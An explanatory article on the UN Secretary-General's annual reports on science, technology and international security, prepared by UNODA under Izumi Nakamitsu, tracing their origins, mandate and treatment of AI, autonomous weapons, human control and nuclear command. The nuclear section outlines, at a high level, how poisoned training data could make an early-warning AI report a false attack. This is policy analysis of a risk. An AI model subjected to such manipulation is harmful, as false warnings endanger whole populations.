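# Izumi Nakamitsu and the UN Secretary-General's reports on science, technology and international security

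## Why the UN reports on new weapons technology, and who writes the reports

Izumi Nakamitsu, a Japanese UN official, has led the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) since 1 May 2017 as High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, with the rank of Under-Secretary-General. UNODA is part of the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres announced her appointment on 29 March of that year and that she would succeed Kim Won-soo of South Korea. She came from the UN Development Programme, where she had worked on crisis response since 2014, and before that she held posts in UN peacekeeping, according to ITU's *Izumi Nakamitsu*, a biography from the UN's telecommunications agency. A conference biography, Sant'Egidio's *Nakamitsu Izumi* (2024), describes her job as overseeing the UN processes through which governments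 set and implement norms on weapons. Her office runs the meetings, drafts the papers and helps with the follow-up.

One of those papers is an annual report to the General Assembly, where all member states sit, on current developments in science and technology and how they could affect international security and disarmament. The series began in 2018. The reports are short (the 2020, 2024 and 2025 editions run from 17 to 20 pages) and are organized by field, starting with artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, then covering areas such as digital technologies, biology and chemistry, aerospace and materials.

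### Terms

The UN Secretariat acknowledged in *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2020) that states have no agreed definition of AI. People generally use the term for computer systems that imitate behaviour associated with human intelligence, such as learning or making decisions. Autonomy is the ability of a system, once activated, to carry out fairly complex tasks without human input or control.

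An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have not agreed on this definition. Much of the argument is about critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. A drone that navigates by itself but leaves an operator to choose the target and fire would not usually count as an autonomous weapon. Some close-in guns on warships choose and engage targets by themselves, and navies were already using them when the 2020 edition appeared. Human control is the disputed requirement that people keep a sufficient role in decisions to use force.

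Since 2017 states have discussed these questions mainly in a group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW expert group). The legal standard they use is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction), not to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution). UN documents also use the terms "AI in the military domain", which covers intelligence, logistics and decision support as well as weapons, and "convergence", which means the combination of technologies, such as AI and biology, that creates new risks or benefits.

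### From the vote of 1988 to the revival of 2017

The idea of such reports is thirty years older than the present series. India brought it to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, in 1988. According to UNODA's history of the agenda item, the Indian delegate argued that states were spending more and more on new weapon systems, that this created uncertainty, and that miniaturisation, large-scale computing and laser technology were changing the security environment. On 7 December 1988 the Assembly adopted resolution 43/77 A by 129 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to follow scientific developments with military potential, evaluate their impact on security and report back in 1990.

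The Secretariat left most of that first report, A/45/568, to outside experts. A consultative meeting in May 1989 chose five fields: nuclear, space, materials, information and biotechnology. Experts wrote a paper on each field, then revised the papers after scientists, strategists, politicians and diplomats from more than 20 countries discussed them at a conference in Sendai, Japan, in April 1990. When the Assembly wanted an update later in the decade, the Secretariat used the same experts again. Their new assessments, issued in 1998, "represented the views of the authors", according to the United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (1999).

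That 1999 document is barely more than a page of text and an annex. The Assembly had asked for recommendations on universal guidelines for international transfers of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Secretariat wrote to member states in March 1999, and only the United States replied, saying it saw no need for such guidelines. The Secretary-General then declined to recommend anything, citing the lack of adequate information from governments.

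The resolution's supporters were still mainly developing countries. The United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2005) lists 25 sponsors, including Bangladesh, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Zambia, but no Western state. After 2006 the Assembly adopted no resolution on the subject for eleven years. India kept the item on the agenda by tabling one-page draft decisions instead of resolutions, including United Nations drafts of 2010 and 2015.

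In 2017 India returned with a full draft. The Permanent Mission of India (2017) began its introduction with what science had done for growth, food security and communication. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote as resolution 72/28, which requested what became the 2018 report. The sponsors were quite different a year later. The committee's record, *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (United Nations, 2018), lists Austria, Croatia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden as original backers of India's next draft, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland as later ones. The text no longer included the transfer guidelines. In the preamble, states recognised the need both to regulate technology transfers and to keep exchanging technology for peaceful uses. Judging by the wording, that balance and the modest request for an overview probably explain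 why Western governments could accept the new text.

### The yearly cycle

Since then the series has depended on a request that states renew each autumn. The 2025 edition came about as follows.

1. On 11 October 2024 India and 17 other states submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee, which already had the 2024 edition before it.
2. The committee adopted the draft without a vote on 6 November. In it, the United Nations' 2024 report under the same title shows, states took note of the existing edition and asked for an updated one.
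3. The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/23.
4. UNODA prepared the update. It appeared as a report of the Secretary-General, the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), dated 22 July.
5. That autumn the committee took up the subject again, with the new edition available, and adopted India's next draft.

Both the committee and the Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote. Such consensus can hide reservations. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament monitoring group, lists explanations of their positions from France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Iran. The committee's language about the report has also become less approving. In 2018 states "welcomed" the report and listed its subjects,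 but by 2023 they only "took note" of it, which in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

The editions so far are listed below. In a document symbol such as A/73/177, 73 is the General Assembly session and 177 is the document's number in that session's series.

| Year | Symbol | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A/73/177 | First edition, with replies from governments |
| 2019 | A/74/122 | Update, with replies from governments |
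| 2020 | A/75/221 | Comprehensive update; UNODA also published an enhanced version |
| 2021 | A/76/182 | Update; UNODA also published an enhanced version |
| 2022 | A/77/188 | Update |
| 2023 | A/78/268 | Update |
| 2024 | A/79/224 | Update, with added material on convergence |
| 2025 | A/80/237 | Update, with added material on international cooperation |

UNODA was due to issue the next edition by 31 August 2026. The UN's undated progress page lists it as "Not started", and no published copy has been found.

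### Further backing from Guterres and from heads of state

Guterres soon gave the series a second basis, in addition to the Assembly's request. IISD (2018) reported that, at a round table in New York on 23 March 2018, he said he would prepare the report the Assembly had asked for and announced his own disarmament initiative, which would deal with the "weapons of the future". The initiative became his Agenda for Disarmament, *Securing Our Common Future*, whose action 24 concerns raising awareness of the implications of new weapon technologies. UNODA gave that action as its reason for producing a second, enhanced version of the 2020 edition, UNODA's *Report of the Secretary-General on current developments in science and technology* (2020).

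The Agenda was Guterres's own programme, and no government had to agree to it. The Pact for the Future carries more weight because heads of state and government adopted it, in September 2024. In paragraph 48(e), they asked the Secretary-General to keep updating member states on new technologies through this report. The First Committee requests one edition at a time, but the Pact sets no end date. If India's resolution lapsed again, as it did after 2006, UNODA could still cite the Pact as a standing request.

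### How the mandate shapes the text

UNODA writes the reports at the request of states, and much of what can seem bland in them follows from what states request. In the resolutions, states ask for an assessment that avoids duplicating work under way elsewhere, and they list many of the bodies doing that work. So the chapters include passages on "relevant intergovernmental processes, bodies and instruments", from which a diplomat can learn where governments are already discussing each technology.

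The resolutions also begin with the value of civilian science. India still presents its text that way. The Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India on the Thematic Debate* (2025) speaks of the need for more cooperation in peaceful uses. UNODA does the same in the reports. The introduction to the 2020 edition warns that efforts to govern new weapons should not hamper any state's economic growth, and the introduction to the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024) raises the same worry in terms of the global South's access to technology.

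Governments submitted their own views for the first two editions. The Assembly expressly requested an annex of these submissions for 2019, and UNODA's archive has replies for 2018 and 2019 but none for later years. By 2023 states were asking simply for an updated report. This change makes it harder to work out which governments hold which views. Readers of the early editions could compare the Secretariat's summary with a particular government's opinion, whereas the later ones contain phrases like "States have expressed concern", with no indication of which states.

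The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which advises the Secretary-General and also serves as the board of trustees of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is less closely connected to the reports. It discussed their subject at both its 2018 sessions, and states have repeatedly encouraged it to continue. Over 2024 and 2025 it ran a foresight exercise on the security effects of science and technology up to 2045, described in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2024). By January 2026 it had moved on to transparency and confidence-building measures, according to the United Nations (2026). The board reports separately, and the resolutions do not require UNODA to adopt its findings.

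The influence of UNIDIR, an autonomous research institute within the UN, is easier to trace because it shows in the footnotes. The AI chapter of the 2020 edition had no footnotes. The one in the 2025 edition has four, all citing works that Yasmin Afina wrote or co-wrote, and UNIDIR published three of those works. UNODA uses a wider range of sources in other chapters, citing the RAND research organisation and even *The New Yorker* on biology, but on military AI the 2025 edition draws on a narrow range of published research. More material from UNIDIR is likely, because UNIDIR (2026) announced a three-year, EU-supported project, launched the previous October, to monitor scientific developments relevant to disarmament.

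The Secretariat works for every member state, including those whose arsenals it has to describe. In its AI chapters of 2020 and 2025, it used almost the same sentence to report that some states had "already tested or fielded a variety of systems", and it never named any of those states. Guterres has been much blunter elsewhere. In the autumn of 2025, the First Committee noted his calls for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, in a draft resolution reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025). He can campaign in his own programme and speeches, but he has less room to do so in a report that states commission by consensus and whose renewal they negotiate every year. The experience of 1999 suggests that the Secretariat will recommend little when governments have not already agreed.

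### Who the author is

The reports are formally the Secretary-General's, but UNODA drafts them. The United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, the page that tracks this part of the Pact, lists UNODA as the lead entity and records that it prepared the 2025 edition. UNODA has also said that it prepared the enhanced version for 2020. It presumably drafted the other editions too, since they cover its own subject and Nakamitsu presents its work to the First Committee. The experts of 1990 and 1998 were responsible for their own papers, but the present reports name no drafter, and Nakamitsu does not sign them.

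Nakamitsu is responsible for the office that writes the reports. Judging by how large bureaucracies tend to work, a draft would ordinarily need approval from her, or from someone acting for her, before it went to Guterres. We can't infer from this who wrote any particular sentence.

Nakamitsu has promoted the series and spoken for her office, but there is no public evidence that she drafted or edited any passage, or chose what a given edition would cover. In 2020 she attended a peace forum in Normandy. The organisers' page, Normandy for Peace's *UN Report on Current developments in science and technology* (2020), says she "shares" the new edition and calls it a report "by the Secretary General". In October 2018 she answered for reports before the First Committee in a session that covered the committee's whole field, with a special focus on UNIDIR, and she held another exchange with the committee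 in 2024. Her deputy took the equivalent session in 2025, and also in 2023, as the United Nations' 2023 report under the same title records. A close match between a report and one of her speeches would not prove that she wrote the report or chose its contents, since the same staff may have worked on both.

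## The reports of 2018 to 2021: defining AI and autonomy

In his *Report of the Secretary-General on the work of the Organization* for 2018, Guterres named autonomous weapons, AI and cyberthreats among the risks that accompany scientific progress. The first of the new reports covered AI and autonomous systems as one of six fields, alongside biology and chemistry, missiles, space, electromagnetic weapons, and materials. The Secretariat focused on applications that armed forces could plausibly deploy within five years.

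In *Envisioning Sustainable Security*, Brehm (2019) examined this first edition for Article 36, a disarmament organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to check the legality of new weapons. Judging by the passages Brehm quotes, the Secretariat did not regard military autonomy as a problem in itself. It wrote that "some degree of autonomy in military systems could have security benefits", and that the accelerating development of new weapons was "not bad per se". It was more concerned that arms-race dynamics had returned in the strategic sphere, that civilian and military research increasingly depended on each other, and that rules were lagging behind.

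The governments that replied in 2018 disagreed about how dangerous the advances were. Jordan thought the speed of progress itself created risks. Switzerland warned that attractive new weapons could endanger existing prohibitions, but expected some of them to spare civilians by allowing more precise force. It also did not want regulation to hamper legitimate military development. The governments differed less over whether new institutions were needed. The United States doubted that a UN panel of experts could achieve anything useful, Japan warned against duplicating existing initiatives, and India, which had sponsored the exercise, saw no immediate need for new forums. These replies gave the Secretariat little encouragement to propose a new body.

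The Secretariat used the 2019 update to cover developments in intergovernmental forums.

### What the 2020 edition means by AI and autonomy

In 2020 the Secretariat wrote a comprehensive new overview, saying that the pace of relevant technology had kept accelerating. States had no agreed definition of AI, so the overview describes the methods usually called AI, such as data analysis, robotics and the recognition of images, speech and text. It gives most attention to machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large sets of data and makes predictions from them, rather than following a programmer's specific instructions for completing a task as ordinary software does. The results therefore depend heavily on the quality of the data.

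The Secretariat did not spell out what this means for weapons. One implication is that a system trained to recognise military vehicles from pictures taken in a desert may do badly in a snow-covered town. A later chapter of the 2020 edition describes a related weakness, noting that researchers had fooled otherwise capable vision and speech recognition systems with very simple manipulations and that malicious actors could do the same.

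Most AI research was civilian, and the Secretariat attributed the recent advances to commercial investment, faster processors and larger data sets. It judged more general AI "arguably still not sophisticated enough to be useful" for many conceivable weapon applications. That judgment is now outdated, as general-purpose models can carry out long and complex software tasks with little supervision.

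The Secretariat sorted autonomous systems into three grades according to what is left for people to do:

- **Human in the loop (semi-autonomous):** the system needs human input at some point during the task.
- **Human on the loop:** the system carries out the task by itself, while a person supervises and can intervene.
- **Human out of the loop (fully autonomous):** the system works without human involvement or supervision.

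These grades fit individual tasks better than whole machines. The same aircraft might land with nobody supervising it and still need an operator's command to fire. The middle grade also assumes that the supervisor has time to intervene. If a gun reacts to an incoming missile faster than its operator can judge the situation, the operator is nominally on the loop but cannot intervene in time. The Secretariat did not raise this difficulty, although it later mentioned the shortage of time when it discussed escalation.

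### The test of critical functions

The Secretariat considered a weapon autonomous if the machine, rather than a human operator, performed the critical functions. The table applies this test to systems mentioned in the 2020 edition.

| System | What it can do by itself | Autonomous in its critical functions? |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun on a warship | Select a target and fire, once activated | Yes |
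| Sentry gun turret on a contested border | Select a target and fire, once activated | Yes |
| Certain guided munitions | Select a specific target after launch, using general or preselected criteria | Yes, in selecting the target |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Take off from a carrier, land and refuel in the air | No, if an operator carries out any attack |
| Intelligence software | Sort and analyse data, including images | No, if people choose the targets and fire |

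The guided munitions are hard to classify because a person decides to launch the weapon, but the weapon then determines what it will hit. Whether that person has "selected" the target depends on how narrow the targeting criteria were, and the 2020 edition gives no way to measure this.

The Secretariat wrote that some deployed weapons could select and engage targets without further human intervention in a limited range of environments, but it avoided explicitly calling any of them an autonomous weapon system. A treaty banning every weapon with this capability would cover guns already in service, so governments that own them have an interest in a narrower definition of the term.

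The test also has a gap where software advises people. Suppose a program picks out a building from surveillance images and an officer approves the strike after a glance at the screen. The weapon is not autonomous by this definition because a person made the decision, even though the program did most of the selecting. In a passage on human rights, the Secretariat observed that using big data and AI to identify and select targets may raise concerns about ethics, data protection and privacy, but it did not connect this to its definition.

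According to the Secretariat, armed forces want such systems because machines can take over tedious or repetitive tasks, or tasks that need more endurance, speed, reliability or precision than a human operator has. This frees people for other work. Non-State armed groups may find the systems attractive for the same reasons.

### How a crisis could escalate

The United Nations text's chapter on wider security effects covers new weapons of every kind and treats AI largely as something that worsens existing dangers. Weapons that are very fast or hard to detect leave an opponent less time to decide how to respond. The problem is worse if the same system can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because the opponent may not know which is coming. Misunderstandings could then lead to unintended escalation, and the Secretariat thought more autonomy in weapons could increase this risk.

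The report also said that some new weapons might lower the threshold for using force. Remotely piloted and autonomous systems can create the impression of war without casualties, and they arguably make it easier to use force where the applicable law is unclear.

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, was already difficult. The Secretariat referred to cases in which a civilian uncrewed aircraft was shot down and it was unclear who had been operating it. States can also act through proxies in cyberspace. The Secretariat expected AI to make attribution harder for both physical and digital attacks.

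The chapter on digital technologies explains how AI helps cyberattackers. Malicious software can learn a network's normal activity and then move through it without standing out. Algorithms can search programs for vulnerabilities, or search social media for details that help an attacker deceive a particular person. Automation also lets attackers flood servers with traffic on a larger scale. The Secretariat included only one sentence on how defenders use AI.

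These dangers appear in separate paragraphs but matter most in combination. Suppose self-spreading software shuts down a country's power grid during a military crisis. The government has little time to respond and cannot quickly tell who sent the software or whether the sender meant it to reach the grid. The Secretariat noted that some military doctrines allow a state to consider using nuclear weapons after an attack on critical infrastructure, so a mistake about attribution could be catastrophic. The 2020 edition's only comment on AI inside nuclear weapon systems is a brief remark that research had intensified.

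Most of these claims are the Secretariat's own, and it qualified many of them with "may" or "could", but it stated as fact that many new technologies reduce the time an opponent has to make decisions. It cited no studies in this chapter and described no case in which an autonomous weapon had caused a crisis to escalate. The argument is plausible, but in 2020 it rested on reasoning about how such weapons would behave rather than any record of their use.

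### Whether a machine can apply humanitarian law

The Secretariat took its clearest position on AI weapons when discussing international humanitarian law. It wrote, in its own name, that nobody had yet shown that an algorithm could reliably make the human-like judgments that distinction, proportionality and precaution require. It added that "many States" had gone further, arguing that no weapon system can ever make such judgments.

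The two claims lead to different policies. If the problem is a lack of proof, a developer could in principle solve it with better systems and convincing tests. A ban would follow much more naturally if machines are inherently incapable of the judgments, because no developer could fix that. By not endorsing the stronger claim, the Secretariat stayed out of an argument that member states had not settled, but it still put the burden of proof on those who want to use such weapons.

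That burden is heavy, for example, in judgments of proportionality. Cameras and sensors may help estimate how many people are in a building, but the military value of destroying it depends on the wider operation and can change within minutes.

One reply is that the machine need not make every legal judgment. A commander could make some of them beforehand by restricting where a weapon operates, for how long and against what. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles over open sea, for example, endangers few civilians. The Secretariat did not consider this reply, though it made two related observations. It noted that existing weapons choose their own targets only in limited environments, and that autonomous systems may have trouble identifying legitimate targets in cluttered, changing places such as towns. The reply seems fairly strong for the naval gun but much weaker for a weapon that searches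 a city.

The complexity of AI systems makes restrictions set in advance harder to rely on. The Secretariat warned that a system may be unpredictable or impossible to explain, and so may fail in ways that nobody foresaw or in ways that a human operator would not fail. It also feared that if some states or groups build AI weapons with little regard for the law and seem to gain from it, others may relax their own standards to avoid a disadvantage. However, it accepted that greater precision may help limit the effects of war on civilians.

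The CCW expert group adopted a consensus report each year from 2017 to 2019, and in 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, which are not legally binding. In them, States affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles left open whether a machine could ever meet the law's requirements. In the 2020 edition, the Secretariat gave the number of principles and referred readers to the group's report for the text.

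### Article 36's criticism

Brehm had published the Article 36 study a year earlier, in July 2019, and objected to the way UN texts described slow-moving governments trying to catch up with innovation. Brehm considered this misleading, because governments fund weapons research, set its aims and buy the results. A government that describes new weapons as simply "emerging" leaves out its own part in producing them. In Brehm's view, this makes innovation seem ungovernable and discourages the institutions that might restrain it. Minor (2019), in *Envisioning sustainable security*, summarised the objection for Article 36 and called for more attention to the ethics of developing weapons at all.

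Brehm also objected to the habit of opening discussions of weapons with praise for technology in general. The 2018 edition called science and technology "overwhelmingly" forces for good, a phrase Guterres also used in a speech. Brehm compared this to condemning human trafficking while pointing out that transport is useful for moving people. UN texts had sometimes been more critical, as in 1978, when member states described competition in refining weapons as a threat to peace and called for limits on it.

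In the 2020 edition, the Secretariat still wrote that technology was "outpacing" the capacity of governance frameworks to understand and manage the risks, and again asked states not to let controls on weapons hamper economic growth. It mentioned commercial funding when explaining the advances in AI, but not military budgets or procurement. It did not recommend that states refrain from developing any particular weapon.

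The Secretariat did discuss some of the drivers, so the charge that it ignored them altogether goes too far. In the 2020 edition it explained that missile defences may prompt rivals to build missiles that evade them, and that states may seek new capabilities to offset those of adversaries they do not trust to obey the law. It had already described in 2018 how faster technology speeds up battle and raises the demand for faster weapons. These passages describe governments reacting to one another, which is close to what Brehm wanted, but they do not cover the budgets and industries behind the weapons.

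The 2020 edition does not present innovation as ungovernable either. The Secretariat discussed the legal reviews that states must carry out before adopting a new weapon, which only make sense if a state can decide against adopting it. It also encouraged states to build regular reviews of science and technology into the operation of their treaties, which resembles the sustained political engagement that Brehm had called for. The 2020 recommendations omit the 2018 commitment to encourage "responsible innovation", which Brehm had criticised for shifting responsibility from governments to scientists and companies. There is no evidence that the criticism caused the change.

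The last recommendation was for annual updates, and UNODA issued the next one in 2021. Brehm had already doubted how much such updates could achieve, since reporting every year on the speed of technology does not slow it down. The recommendation was meant only to keep governments aware of developments they might then decide to regulate.

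## The reports of 2022 to 2026: language models, nuclear command and separate reports on military AI

After 2021 UNODA continued to issue yearly updates, each with a special theme alongside its regular chapters. The 2022 theme, according to UNODA's yearbook, was what new technologies mean for the existing law on the use of force. In 2023 the theme was gender, and the Secretariat also widened the AI chapter to include uncrewed systems such as drones, as UNODA noted in its next yearbook.

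In the same years the CCW expert group moved closer to practical rules on autonomous weapons. It could not agree on possible measures in 2022, although more states were coming to support a combination of bans and regulations. In 2023 it concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The words "when necessary" leave each government much discretion, but such limits could let a commander make some of the legal judgments in advance, an idea the Secretariat had not considered in 2020.

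### Testing, language models and weapons without AI

In the 2024 edition, the United Nations Secretariat singled out the difficulty of testing military AI. It noted general agreement that such systems should be "robust", meaning technically reliable and safe, but wrote that battlefields are likely to differ from test environments. A program that recognises 95 out of 100 tanks on a training ground, for example, might recognise far fewer once an enemy camouflages the tanks, parks them among lorries and interferes with the sensors.

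The Secretariat gave three reasons why a decision support system or an autonomous weapon might fail to distinguish civilians from combatants: unreliable data, errors in recognising patterns, and a lack of understanding of context. Including decision support systems partly filled a gap in the 2020 definitions, which did not cover software that picks a target for an officer to approve. The Secretariat also warned that using AI to target on a large scale could make the rules of proportionality and precaution harder to follow. It did not explain why, but staff would presumably have less time to check each target if software proposed hundreds of them.

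The 2024 edition also covers large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions or write prose and computer code. Developers can adapt a model to many tasks, including military ones. The Secretariat feared that people would misuse the models to create new weapons, and that problems could arise even when responsible armed forces used them. It also saw a risk in openly released models, which anyone can download and developers cannot easily withdraw. Openness also supports innovation, and the Secretariat took no side in the current debate over how to balance openness with oversight. In a footnote, it acknowledged that people still disagreed about how much open models help malicious users.

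The Secretariat pointed out that an autonomous weapon does not need AI. A ship's gun can select its own targets by following a fixed rule, such as firing at any object that approaches above a certain speed. AI can extend what such weapons do by combining data from radars and satellites to identify a target, steering through varied terrain, choosing a course of action and learning from past missions. Learning from missions makes testing even harder, because the system keeps changing after its developers have tested it.

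A treaty would need to address both AI and autonomous weapons to cover AI that only gives advice as well as weapons that follow fixed instructions without using AI.

### The dispute over human control

Many states told the CCW expert group that weapons operating entirely without human control may be unlawful or unethical. In the 2024 edition, the Secretariat recorded disagreement about how much control people need to have over a system at each stage of its life, from design to retirement. States also disagreed about whether humanitarian law requires human control at all.

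They have not settled on a term. The Secretariat listed several in use, including "meaningful human control", "human oversight", "appropriate human judgment" and "human agency", but did not explain how they differ. The choice could have practical consequences. For example, a commander might study an area carefully and then launch a loitering munition, a drone that circles in the air until it crashes into a target, with no means of calling it back. The commander has arguably exercised judgment but given up control, so a government that owns such drones could accept a rule requiring human judgment but object to one requiring human control.

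A separate report by the Secretary-General, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), gives a fuller account of the dispute. UNODA compiled this report, A/79/88, from governments' written views. Governments wanted people to retain:

- enough information about the weapon and the situation to comply with the law
- the ability to exercise the judgment that humanitarian law requires
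- the power to limit tasks and targets, and the duration, area and scale of use
- the power to change the weapon's mission
- the power to interrupt the weapon or switch it off.

The loitering munition in the example would fail the last two tests. Several governments added that human input is not enough if it is "nominal", meaning that it makes no real difference to how the weapon selects or attacks a target. An officer who approves every suggestion without examining it might be giving only nominal input.

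At least one government considered the focus on meaningful human control unhelpful and opposed a single standard. Another view was that control may help armed forces meet their obligations under humanitarian law but is not an end in itself. On that view, a weapon that reliably obeyed the law without supervision would be acceptable, whereas no improvement in accuracy would be enough if control matters in itself, for example because a machine should never decide to kill a person. Guterres treated control as mattering in itself in his conclusions to A/79/88, where he called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed".

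Several governments also wanted to exclude certain air and missile defences from the category of lethal autonomous weapons. They argued that these systems are defensive, follow predictable algorithms and have been in service for decades without legal controversy.

### AI in nuclear command

In 2020 the Secretariat commented only briefly on AI in nuclear weapon systems. By 2024 it had developed a much fuller argument about nuclear command, control and communications, the network a state uses to detect an attack and send orders to its nuclear forces. It wrote that engineers first developed nuclear weapons when computing was at an early stage, and gave little thought to AI or cybersecurity.

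The dangers it described could combine as follows:

1. A nuclear-armed state uses AI to interpret signals from its radars and early warning satellites.
2. An adversary inserts false or misleading examples into the data used to train the system, a technique called data poisoning, and the system later reports an attack that is not happening.
3. The system is a "black box", which means that people can see its output but not how it reached it. Officers therefore have trouble checking the warning.
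4. AI has also speeded up other military operations, so leaders have less time to wait for confirmation.
5. They order a launch in response to the false warning.

An adversary could also cause a false alarm by hacking an early warning system or feeding it fake signals. During a war, a government that feared such interference might use its nuclear weapons first, before it lost the ability to. The Secretariat listed ten points where attackers might get in, including communications with submarines, positioning data from satellites and laboratories that assemble weapons.

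Keeping a person in charge of the launch order would not remove this danger, because that person may be acting on false information. A political promise of human control therefore gives more protection if it also covers the systems that inform the decision. In a working paper that the Secretariat quoted, three nuclear-armed states committed themselves to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Guterres asked for less in 2025, when he urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. At its next session, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those with AI, according to a United Nations press release. The Assembly's wording covers warning and communications equipment as well as the final order.

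The argument about nuclear escalation still rested on reasoning, and the Secretariat cited no case in which AI had produced a false nuclear warning. It took its list of vulnerable points from a 2017 UNIDIR study. But the mechanism it described is more specific than the general remarks about speed in 2020, and a government could use it as a checklist for its own systems.

### What changed in 2025

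The AI chapter of the 2025 edition instead deals mostly with data and management. The United Nations Secretariat wrote that good data make military AI more reliable, but that sensors can fail, data sets can contain harmful biases, and representative data are scarce for some settings. Developers are trying to fill the gaps with synthetic, or artificially generated, data. This may not solve the testing problem described in 2024, since a simulated battlefield includes only the conditions its designers thought of.

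The Secretariat called for governments to intervene at each stage of a system's life, from design and development through deployment and use to decommissioning, instead of relying on one approval before it enters service. A growing number of states had adopted national strategies for this purpose. The Secretariat did not mention humanitarian law in its analysis of AI, although it did in the chapters on drones and digital technology.

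The drone chapter describes how jamming encourages autonomy. Operators usually control drones by radio, and an enemy can jam the signal, so armed forces put more AI on board to let the drone manage without the link. The Secretariat had made the same point in 2024, and in 2025 it added that AI was also improving the jammers by allowing them to analyse signals and adapt in real time. Each side's progress therefore gives the other a reason to automate further. The Secretariat did not connect this with human control, but an operator also needs the radio link to supervise the drone or call off an attack.

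The reports became more precise about biological weapons. The 2024 edition contained a broad warning that AI could lower the cost and difficulty of making biological weapons and help to design, produce and spread harmful agents. In 2025 the Secretariat distinguished between biological design tools and language models. Biological design tools, which help scientists create proteins and other molecules, might produce agents that evade export controls, because these controls tend to rely on lists of known agents. Language models might reduce the expertise needed by helping a less experienced person find materials and information.

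On the second risk, the Secretariat wrote that companies had started preliminary assessments, and cited one study from RAND and one from the AI developer OpenAI. Both studies dated from January 2024, about eighteen months before the edition appeared, and developers had released much stronger models in the meantime. The Secretariat also mentioned assessments by national AI safety institutes but didn't give their results.

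The Secretariat warned in 2024 that robotic laboratories run by AI could let non-specialists carry out complex chemical syntheses and might make dangerous substances in secret. In 2025 it reported that language models were increasingly able to plan a synthesis, design experiments and analyse the results. The same methods could help inspectors trace the origin of a chemical.

The new special theme was international cooperation. The Secretariat divided the help that countries need into technical infrastructure, national policy and law, training, and support for taking part in negotiations. This theme suited the developing countries that had long supported India's resolution, but it took up much of the space that the previous year's report had given to dangerous combinations of technologies. The 2025 edition contains nothing on the human control dispute or on AI in nuclear command.

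### Two separate reports on military AI

UNODA dropped both passages when it replaced the chapter on 2024's special theme, convergence, with one on cooperation. It moved neither passage into the regular AI chapter, probably because governments had begun to discuss these subjects elsewhere, and their resolutions on the series ask UNODA to avoid duplicating such work.

The Secretariat observed in the 2024 edition that no intergovernmental process under the UN dealt with the responsible life cycle of military AI. That December, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on the subject, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to a United Nations press release. In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly called for discussions of military AI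 to complement those on autonomous weapons. It also requested a report from the Secretary-General, which the United Nations published in 2025 as *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78).

The dates support this explanation better for nuclear command than for human control. A/80/78 appeared in June 2025, shortly before that year's science and technology report. UNODA still included a passage on the dispute over human control in the 2024 edition, even though A/79/88, which deals with human control at length, is dated 1 July 2024, three weeks earlier.

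UNODA prepared the two dedicated reports differently from the series. It invited states, international organisations, civil society, scientists and industry to submit views, summarised those from states and printed the submissions in annexes. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, counted 73 states and 33 civil society organisations that contributed to A/79/88. For A/80/78, contributors had only two months to reply, and the annex contains replies from 31 governments. The United States answered the first request but is not among the 31.

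| | Science and technology report, 2025 | Autonomous weapons report, A/79/88 | Military AI report, A/80/78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | UNODA's overview of research and UN discussions | Submissions received by 25 May 2024 | Submissions received by 11 April 2025 |
| Scope | New technologies relevant to weapons and war | Lethal autonomous weapons | Military AI, mainly apart from lethal autonomous weapons |
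| Governments' own texts | Not included | In an annex | In an annex |
| Main proposal | Find forums to discuss how technologies interact | A treaty with bans and regulations | A dedicated UN process |

With the annexes, readers can again look up which governments held a view and how they argued for it, as they could in the first two editions of the series.

Governments replying for A/79/88 mainly debated legal limits on weapons. Many supported a two-tier approach that would ban systems that cannot comply with the law and regulate the others, while several thought existing law was sufficient. For A/80/78, governments wrote more about possible benefits, including faster intelligence analysis, maintenance, bomb disposal and better protection of civilians. They also raised concerns about excessive trust in AI, shorter decision times and loss of human control. Some again objected to "meaningful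 human control", saying that such concepts were poorly defined or could hamper legitimate research.

A/80/78 covers nuclear command in less detail than the 2024 edition. Several states expressed concern and Guterres made his recommendation about launch decisions, but the summary does not explain how poisoned data or opaque outputs might lead to a mistaken launch. The new process therefore gave the subject more political attention, but the latest edition of the series no longer includes the UN's technical explanation of it.

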